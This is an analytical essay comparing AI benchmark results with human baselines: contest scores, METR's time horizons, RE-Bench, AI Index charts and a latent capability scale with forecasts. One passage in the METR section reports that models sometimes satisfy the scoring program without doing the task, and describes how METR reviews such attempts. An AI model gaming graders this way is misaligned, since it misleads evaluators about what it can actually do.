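The AtCoder result is stronger evidence because the system beat the 12 finalists' combined score as well as each individual's. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), two of the five problems went unsolved by all 12 finalists, so their combined score, counting every problem that at least one of them solved, was three out of five.

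The winning system at the 2026 IOI came from Nvidia. Ginsburg says it had the same time, internet access and submission limits as the contestants, but these limits do not equalise computing power. Nvidia reported the AI score itself, while the human score was reported independently. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics with 3 golds* (2026) names the human winner as Xu Qiwen, a Chinese school student who beat nearly 400 others.

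The claims about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are less certain. Human graders mark contestants' proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP report, says seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores in 2026. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, claimed perfect scores for their models. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading, but the report quotes only the companies on the AI scores. The organisers do not seem to have confirmed either score publicly.

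The claims are plausible because the best systems were already close to a perfect score in 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). An American investor also said that four other AI models scored 42 when he gave them the 2026 problems, but this was an informal test.

### What a perfect score leaves unknown

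A model and a student can both score 42 out of 42 even if one is far better than the other. The student might have needed every minute and solved the last problem by luck, while the model might have been able to solve much harder problems. The exam has no harder problems, so the scores can't show the difference.

A perfect score sets a rough minimum on a solver's true success rate, but no maximum. A solver with a 61% chance on each of the IMO's six problems would solve all six about one time in 20, so a perfect score there is weak evidence that the true rate is much above 61%. For the ICPC's 12 problems, the equivalent figure is 78%. Under the formula for expected place, a model that always finishes first would need an infinite rating.

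Even when a system gets a perfect score, its solving times can give some indication of how close the problems were to its limit. OpenAI's system usually finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by The Decoder. In the 2026 final, it got a perfect score but needed about three hours for one problem and even longer for another, so those two were evidently much closer to its limit.

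Open-ended problems avoid the ceiling. In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a task with no known perfect answer. OpenAI's system came second there in 2025, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, and won in 2026. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its winning score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. Even a rough estimate like this gives a better idea of the size of the lead than a perfect score could.

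### Contestants as an expert baseline

Contests have several advantages over the other baselines. Competitors have often trained for years and care about the result, and the answer keys are unusually reliable. Before a Codeforces contest, experienced testers try to write wrong programs that pass the tests, and competitors can later add inputs that expose mistakes in other people's programs. The tests check what a program does, so they avoid the main fault of SWE-bench Verified, which was requiring a program to resemble the reference solution.

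The competitors are experts in contests, and many have never worked as programmers. IOI contestants are still at school, IMO contestants must be under 20, and Codeforces mixes students and hobbyists with professionals. A senior engineer who has never practised contest problems could easily have a lower rating than a good student. Beating 99% of Codeforces competitors therefore doesn't show that a model would beat 99% of professional programmers. Working out how it ranks among professionals would require testing them.

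Contest problems are also short and self-contained. The organisers state exactly what the program should do, and tests determine whether it works. Professional programmers often have to find out what a user wants, change large existing codebases and satisfy colleagues who will maintain the result. A model could win a contest and still write patches that maintainers reject, as many did in METR's study. Time limits reward speed, which matters less in most professional work, and can lower people's scores, as they probably did for the olympiad gold medallist who took MATH.

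AI may also be making online contests a worse human baseline. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating fell from above 2300 to about 1900 over a series of recent contests. They suggest that organisers may have chosen problems that are hard for models, to deter people from cheating with AI. If so, ratings from these contests understate how well models do on ordinary problems. Any cheating that still succeeds would also make models look worse, because they would be ranked against people using AI. Supervised finals prevent most cheating but have far fewer competitors. Only 12 people faced OpenAI's system in AtCoder's algorithm division.

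## METR's time horizons: tasks measured in expert hours

METR, which ran the study of maintainers, also measures AI models' ability in human working time, a scale that has no maximum, unlike a contest score. If a model completes half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. METR uses how long people take to set the difficulty of each task, and does not compare the model's success rate with theirs.

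The horizon measures the length of tasks in expert hours, not how long a model can work by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, explains that AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From working times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets:

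- SWAA has 66 tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from a minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.

In a typical 56-minute task, the solver works out from examples how to convert data files to a new format, then writes a program to do it.

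METR's testers attempt a task under nearly the same conditions as the models, and METR times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. Each model then makes about eight attempts at each task, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results. The probability that the model completes a task of length t is

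1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while the task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1. The curve crosses 50% at two hours, midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

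In general, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. METR (2026) pointed out that a model that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Its new successes flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks.

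A model's chance of success on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Who set the task lengths

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. For the rest, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

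METR's paper reports that human experts succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%. An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same number of successes, which would be 62%. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A model with a 50% success rate on such a task therefore succeeds at least as often as the experts used to set its length.

Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in eight, and the other two give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is four hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least eight hours each, the geometric mean of all four times is at least 5.7 hours, or 41% more.

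Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because some people lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The bonuses also encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task that was likely to pay better. The time spent on such attempts is a poor measure of how long the task takes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Its author relied on AI for nearly all the code.

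Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the people, using the same method as for the models. They had paid people for up to eight hours per task, so they expected a horizon of about eight hours, but got about an hour and a half. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, had already passed the people whose times define the scale. Kwa and colleagues think the way they paid people made the human figure artificially low. They are probably right, in which case their data can't show how often a well-motivated professional would succeed.

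### Newcomers and maintainers

The hired professionals were new to each task, while most programmers work on code they already know. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes.

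The three models tested on these issues did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. If the ratio of contractors' to maintainers' times on those few issues held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

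Leaving out failed attempts probably makes models' horizons too short relative to all the people who tried the tasks, but the horizons are much too long relative to an employee who knows the code.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

If every human time were measured as twice its true length, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Researchers are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

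Errors that depend on a task's length affect the trend. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. The annotators' time estimates for that benchmark were particularly low for the easiest tasks, which probably made the weaker models' horizons too short and progress look too fast. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, which would make long tasks seem shorter than they are and progress look too slow. The available data aren't enough to test this.

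Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

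How people spend their time may partly explain this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task can take ten minutes mainly because its instructions are long, and long instructions are little obstacle to a model.

The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from 26 to 61. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this had a relatively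 small effect.

### Too few long tasks

The scale has no maximum, but METR can only measure a horizon if it has enough tasks that the model fails. The January update raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than in the old set, and the other 26 have estimated lengths. METR bases its estimates on experts' judgement or on how long its staff took when checking the tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the estimates for HCAST as forecasts by the tasks' creators.

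Measuring the long tasks properly would take a lot of paid work. If half of all attempts fail, timing five successful attempts at a 16-hour task would take about 160 hours. Thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, almost twice the total for the original study.

The confidence intervals became very wide as models approached the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but does not take the number literally. She notes that long tasks are rare and that their human times are more often guesses. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a minimum of 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder.

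| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

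The first five rows are METR's figures from January. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so its current values for those models may differ somewhat.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model with a true success rate of only 55% on tasks this long would still complete all five about one time in 20. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

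With so few long tasks, a single disputed result can also have a large effect. Suppose METR judged a model only on five 16-hour tasks, with β fixed at 1. Completing three would give a horizon of 24 hours, and completing four would give 64 hours. The real calculation uses all the tasks, so one result matters less, but the long tasks still largely determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

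Some results are disputed because models find ways to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and several people review suspicious ones before METR settles the scores. Counting such an attempt as a success can credit a model with an ability it doesn't have, but counting it as a failure can hide an ability, since the model might have done the task as intended without the shortcut.

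On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks also seem to be estimates.

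### When people and AI have equal time

A time horizon uses human time to measure difficulty, whereas RE-Bench, the set of seven research tasks, originally used time as a budget for both humans and AI agents. Wijk and colleagues (2024) introduced it with results from 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. One task is to make a training program run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Scores on such tasks can keep rising as the solver finds better solutions, so they can be used to compare how much humans and AI agents gain from extra time.

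| Total time per task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts narrowly outscored the best AI agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

AI looks far ahead of experts in the first row and far behind them in the last. The AI agents could write and test a solution within minutes, but gained less from additional hours than people did. People needed time to understand the problem before they could improve on the starting code.

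The 32 hours could be split across several attempts. The experts' score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by different people. The last row is therefore closer to an any-of-four score, like the combined score of the FrontierMath teams, than to the score of one expert working for 32 hours.

Giving experts and AI agents equal time does not give them equal resources, because an agent can run many experiments in an hour and its cost depends on how much computing power it uses. The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

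For the time-horizon calculation, Kwa and colleagues counted a model as passing an RE-Bench task if it at least matched the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, Opus 4.6 would have a 60% chance of completing a typical eight-hour task, so the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has probably gone. However, this prediction comes from METR's whole set of tasks, not from a new comparison on RE-Bench, and it doesn't show whether the model or the experts would score higher with 32 hours each.

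### Horizons outside the test suite

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the solver is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

In the November update, METR tested models on some work that requires more judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model chooses what to work on.

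Data from real research also gives much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

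METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's estimates. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter. The 80% figures are much less certain, since they come from extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data.

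In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the 80% horizon and argues that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He also thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

Some of the gap may arise because the two horizons count different workers' hours. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, a task that takes one of them 2.2 hours could take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, at the ratios Kwa and colleagues found. METR's minimum of 16 hours for Mythos Preview falls within that range. However, the ratios come from only five issues, and the two sets of results cover different models, so this is far from proof that the figures agree. Timing newcomers on a sample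 of OpenAI's tasks would show how much of the gap remains when both horizons use the same kind of worker.

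## Many benchmarks on one human scale

A human baseline covers only one benchmark, so it can't show how AI compares with people overall. To combine benchmarks, some researchers divide each AI score by the human score on the same benchmark and plot the results together. Others fit a single ability scale to scores from many benchmarks and then work out where people fall on it.

### Dividing by the human score

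The AI Index chart takes the first approach. It covers 11 benchmarks between 2012 and 2025, from image classification to SWE-bench Verified. For each benchmark and year, Stanford HAI plots the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so a line at 100% marks human level on all of them.

That line represents very different people depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, it is a hypothetical exam candidate who is good at every subject. On GPQA Diamond, it is the people who validated the questions, and on MMMU, it is the best-scoring college seniors. On OSWorld, which tests operating a computer, the baseline appears to be the 72.4% scored by computer science students who didn't know the software.

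The highest possible score also differs between benchmarks. It is 111% of the human baseline on MMLU, 123% on GPQA Diamond and 138% on OSWorld, so a curve that flattens just above 100% may have done so only because scores are close to the benchmark's maximum.

How models compare with people on the chart also depends on which benchmarks Stanford HAI included. The chart omits ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks that the same chapter describes. The best model scored about 50% on it and people about 90%, which would put the model at 56% of the human baseline.

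GPQA Diamond shows how much the result depends on the baseline and the formula. Stanford HAI gives the best score of 2025 as 93% and the human baseline as 81.2%, which puts the model at 115% of the human baseline. The experts OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7%, which would put the same model at 133%.

Both figures include credit for guessing. Subtracting the 25% chance level from both the model's score and the human score raises the figures to 121% and 152%. This correction raises the figure for any model above the human baseline and lowers it for any model below. GPT-4's original score of 39%, for example, drops from 48% of the validators' score to 25%.

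Comparing errors makes the model's lead look even larger. The validators got 18.8% of their answers wrong and the model got 7% wrong, so the validators' error rate was 2.7 times as high. For OpenAI's experts, the ratio is 4.3. This ratio has no maximum, but near the top of a benchmark it depends heavily on the answer key. Specialists have questioned the key on seven Diamond questions, or 3.5% of the set. If all seven keys are wrong, and both the model and the experts lost marks for answering those questions correctly, then half of the model's apparent errors were correct answers and the ratio for OpenAI's experts rises to almost 8.

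### Measuring from the starting score

Douwe Kiela and three colleagues added a second reference point in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post from 2023. They set the human score to 0 and the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark to −1. A later score X then becomes

(X − H) / |S − H|

where H is the human score and S is the starting score. Chance drops out of this formula, because subtracting 25 points from all three scores leaves the result unchanged.

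The table shows the result of applying each method to the 93% score on GPQA Diamond, with GPT-4's 39% as the starting score. The last column shows the result a perfect score would give when compared with the validators and with OpenAI's experts.

| Method | Against the validators (81.2%) | Against OpenAI's experts (69.7%) | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score divided by baseline | 115% | 133% | 123% or 143% |
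| The same, corrected for chance | 121% | 152% | 133% or 168% |
| Human error rate divided by the model's | 2.7 | 4.3 | none |
| Contextual AI's scale | +0.28 | +0.76 | +0.45 or +0.99 |

The model leads both groups in every row, but the size of its lead varies a lot. Changing the baseline shifts the plain percentage by 18 points. Correcting for chance shifts it by 6 points against the validators and by 19 against OpenAI's experts.

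Results on Contextual AI's scale also depend on which models the benchmark's creators tested. If they had tested only a weak model that scored 28%, the +0.28 in the table would be +0.22. The formula fails if the first model beats the human baseline. On MMLU, the first model, GPT-3, scored 43.9% and crowdworkers scored 34.5%, so with crowdworkers as the baseline, GPT-3's score on the scale would be +1 instead of −1.

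The scale works better for its original purpose of showing how quickly models close the gap once a benchmark appears. On GLUE, they closed it in less than a year, and on SuperGLUE even faster. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) republishes the figures for 12 benchmarks, with the starting score at −100. The data end in 2023, so the chart leaves out most of the models that have since passed expert baselines.

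### The claim of "near 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

In the text beside its chart, Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. It reports a top score of 76.8% in February 2026 later in the same chapter. The two statements are compatible only if the first gives percentages of the human baseline.

The main findings at the front of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) support that reading, because they describe a rise to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". The web summary, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), shortens this to "near 100%". Readers of the summary alone will conclude that models solved nearly every task in 2025, but the top model in the chapter failed almost one in four.

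Stanford HAI doesn't give the human baseline it divided by, and the appendix to the technical chapter lists no human scores. According to the appendix, the model scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and companies' own publications, and the AI Index assumes the companies' scores are accurate.

Readers can only estimate the baseline by working backwards from the top score. If "close to 100%" means at least 95%, a top score of 76.8% implies a baseline between 77% and 81%. That score comes from a comparison in which every model used the same agent software. The best score from any developer at the time was 80.9%, which implies a baseline between 81% and 85%.

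No published test of engineers produced a score in either range, and the obvious candidates don't fit:

- The original human patches score 100% on the tests, which would put the models at 77% or 81%.
- Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%, and would put the models at 90% at most.
- The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of the human patches, which would put the models well above 100%.

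A score of 80.9% is about 97% of 83.6%, the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit of the tests. That ceiling is an estimate of what a perfect engineer could score, not a human baseline. Without a stated denominator, readers can't check the 97% claim or update it when a new model comes out.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) avoids this problem by stating both denominators in the caption of its relative chart.

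### One scale for models and benchmarks

Percentages of a baseline treat every point as equally hard to gain, and they need a human score for every benchmark. A latent capability scale needs neither. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the project. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

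1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is the Rasch model with a slope added, applied to average scores on whole benchmarks because results for single questions are often unavailable.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five model-benchmark pairs have no score. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale, because scores from other models link their benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, and set that benchmark's slope to 1.

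On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39% and o1 scored 77.3%. Fitting the formula to these scores and the two models' capabilities gives a slope of about 2.5 and a difficulty of about 1.8. The resulting curve predicts 86% for o3, between OpenAI's figure of 87.7% and the 84.1% that Vals AI measured.

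The same curve converts human scores into capability values. The validators' 81.2% corresponds to 2.38, between o3-mini and o4-mini, while the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts corresponds to 2.12, just above GPT-4.5. The choice of baseline therefore shifts "expert level" by 0.26 units, or about six months of AI progress.

Random guessing and answer-key errors also distort the results. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that scores on four-option tests start at about 25% and that errors in a benchmark can keep the maximum below 100%, but their basic formula uses a range of 0% to 100%. On the GPQA curve, someone who guesses at random gets a capability of 1.34, not far below Claude 2.0 at 1.40. GPQA's non-experts, who scored slightly below chance, get 1.26. If answer-key errors cap scores at 96.5%, a solver who is always right gets only 3.13.

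Such distortions partly average out when each model is scored on many benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. A single number still doesn't capture some differences between models. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photo was taken.

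### Human groups entered as models

A capability score of 2.54 means little to most people, so General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to the scale. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into categories and entered each category as if it were another AI model.

| Group | Capability | Scores entered |
|---|---:|---|
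| Average people | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performers | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

The whole human side of the scale is based on these 14 scores. There may be only 13, because the Policy Lab also lists TriviaQA among the benchmarks it removed from the main analysis. Ho and colleagues dropped any AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, a rule that would have excluded every human group except the skilled generalists.

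The Policy Lab refitted the scale after changing the set of benchmarks and the zero point, so its values aren't exactly comparable with the original ones. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the new scale and 2.65 on the original. Domain experts are level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the committees and the top performers are above GPT-5, the strongest model in the data.

Several of the 14 scores don't measure what their group labels suggest. Among the domain experts' scores, the 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate, and the way questions were selected inflated the 81.2% on GPQA Diamond.

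The evidence for the committees is weaker. The Policy Lab defines a committee's score as a majority vote or an average team score, but the 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one of eight teams solved. The average team solved 19%. The finance figure is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. Ho and colleagues also warn that their scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them. If that applies to FrontierMath, the scale also overstates the capability of anyone who solved some of its problems.

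The top performers are one mathematician and one player of a geography game. The mathematician, an olympiad gold medallist, scored 90% on 20 problems drawn from the whole MATH test, but the Policy Lab lists the result under level 5, the hardest level. It makes the same mistake with the 40% scored by the computer science student, whom it counts as a skilled generalist. The Policy Lab gives Fields Medal mathematicians as an example of top performers, but none of them supplied a score.

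GeoBench probably accounts for most of the 4.53 estimate. The estimate is the capability that minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A solver far above MATH's difficulty is predicted to score almost 100%, 10 points more than the medallist did. That difference hardly grows as the capability rises further, so the MATH score does little to limit the estimate. The position of the best humans on a scale of technical ability would then depend mainly on someone who is very good at recognising places in photos. GeoBench is also one of the two benchmarks that Ho and colleagues use to show where their scale predicts poorly.

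### Why average people can outrank experts

The Policy Lab's main analysis leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, WinoGrande and SimpleBench, because their designers meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the Policy Lab put them back, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

This happens because the scale measures difficulty by how badly AI models do. Suppose models do poorly on a picture puzzle, which gets a difficulty of 3, and better on a chemistry exam, which gets 1.5. Both have a slope of 2. Ordinary people score 90% on the puzzle, so the formula gives them a capability of 4.1. Chemists score 90% on the exam and get 2.6. The chemists would presumably have matched ordinary people on the puzzle, but they never took it.

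The real data have the same gap. Three volunteers scored 100% on a test of simple visual physics and nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, while the experts' scores come almost entirely from hard exams. To see how much the gap mattered, the Policy Lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then ranked above average people again, although average people still ranked higher than they should.

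The Policy Lab suspects that the remaining problem is the lack of scores for average people on the hard benchmarks. More data would help, but it might also show that one number is not enough to describe people's capability. If the ordinary people in the example took the chemistry exam and scored 30%, their capability would be 1.1 based on the exam and 4.1 based on the puzzle. Any value in between would predict both scores badly. A single number works better for AI models because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

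Leaving out the eight benchmarks is reasonable for comparing technical knowledge. But the expected order, from average people up to top performers, appears only after the Policy Lab removes the benchmarks that disrupt it, so the order is weak evidence that the scale works for people. The Policy Lab is working on a version with several scales of difficulty, and asks for studies that give easy benchmarks to experts and hard ones to average people.

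### Does employment refute the labels?

According to the Policy Lab, the best models passed average people in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. A reader objected in the comments that this clearly can't be true in some sense, because people in all three groups are still employable. The reader thought the labels obscured the real finding that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's time horizons had already shown.

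The Policy Lab replied that it had never claimed models could replace these people at work. It warned in its post that benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long, repeated effort. But it maintained that real experts had taken these tests in limited time and done worse than the leading models.

The reply is mostly right about GPQA Diamond but wrong about MMLU, which no group of experts took. Employment is also a poor test of a claim about exam questions, because few jobs consist of answering them. The objection to the labels is still a good one, because "average human" sounds like a description of a person but refers to two or three scores from crowdworkers.

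Converting the groups' capabilities into time horizons shows how badly the labels travel. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly

e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and that this formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-5 about three hours, close to METR's measurements. Applied to the human groups, it gives average people a horizon of 5 seconds, skilled generalists 3 minutes, domain experts 2 hours and committees 10 hours. Top performers get 3,100 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

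These figures are absurd as descriptions of people. Anyone can finish a task that takes longer than five seconds, and the gold medallist's score comes from problems that took about three minutes each. The formula works for AI models because models that know more also tend to complete longer tasks, but a crowdworker who fails a law exam can still run a shop for years. Matching a group's capability on this scale is therefore weak evidence that a model could do that group's work.

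### The forecast for top performers

The Policy Lab extends the trend of the three best models at each date and forecasts that AI will reach the level of its top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The crossing date depends heavily on how fast models are assumed to improve. The Policy Lab's dates imply a gain of about 0.82 units a year, about 50% faster than the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues found. At 0.55 units a year, a model starting from the domain experts' level in May 2025 would reach 4.53 around the end of 2028. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation reaches only about 4.4 by October 2028. They also found that progress sped up to 0.69 units a year after April 2024, which would put the crossing in spring 2028. The Policy Lab's rate may be higher than theirs partly because the strongest models are further from the rest on the refitted scale.

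The Policy Lab points out that the interval also leaves out uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the capability scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising their score from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 units to their estimated capability. That would delay the crossing by 11 months, which is more than the 10-month width of the published interval.

METR's measurements from early 2026 are consistent with both the slower and the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which the formula converts to a capability of 3.0. The slower trend predicted about 2.9 for that date and the faster one about 3.2. METR's confidence interval for the model, 5 to 66 hours, converts to capabilities from 2.8 to 3.5.

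Direct contests with top performers suggest that the forecast was too late, at least for short problems with checkable answers. The Policy Lab's trend put the best models at about 3.6 in September 2026, almost a full unit below top performers. By then, AI systems had outscored every human contestant at the AtCoder finals and the informatics olympiad. GPT-6 Astra had also solved nearly all of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, although the Policy Lab had cited FrontierMath as a sign that models could not yet match elite performance.

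If the models were at about 3.6, 4.53 is too high a threshold for the best competitive programmers. If they were already above 4.53, progress was much faster than the trend. Researchers could find out which is true by refitting the scale with the 2026 models, but only if they include benchmarks those models still fail. GPQA Diamond would not help, because its curve predicts 98.9% at a capability of 3.6 and 99.9% at 4.53, both above its likely answer-key ceiling.
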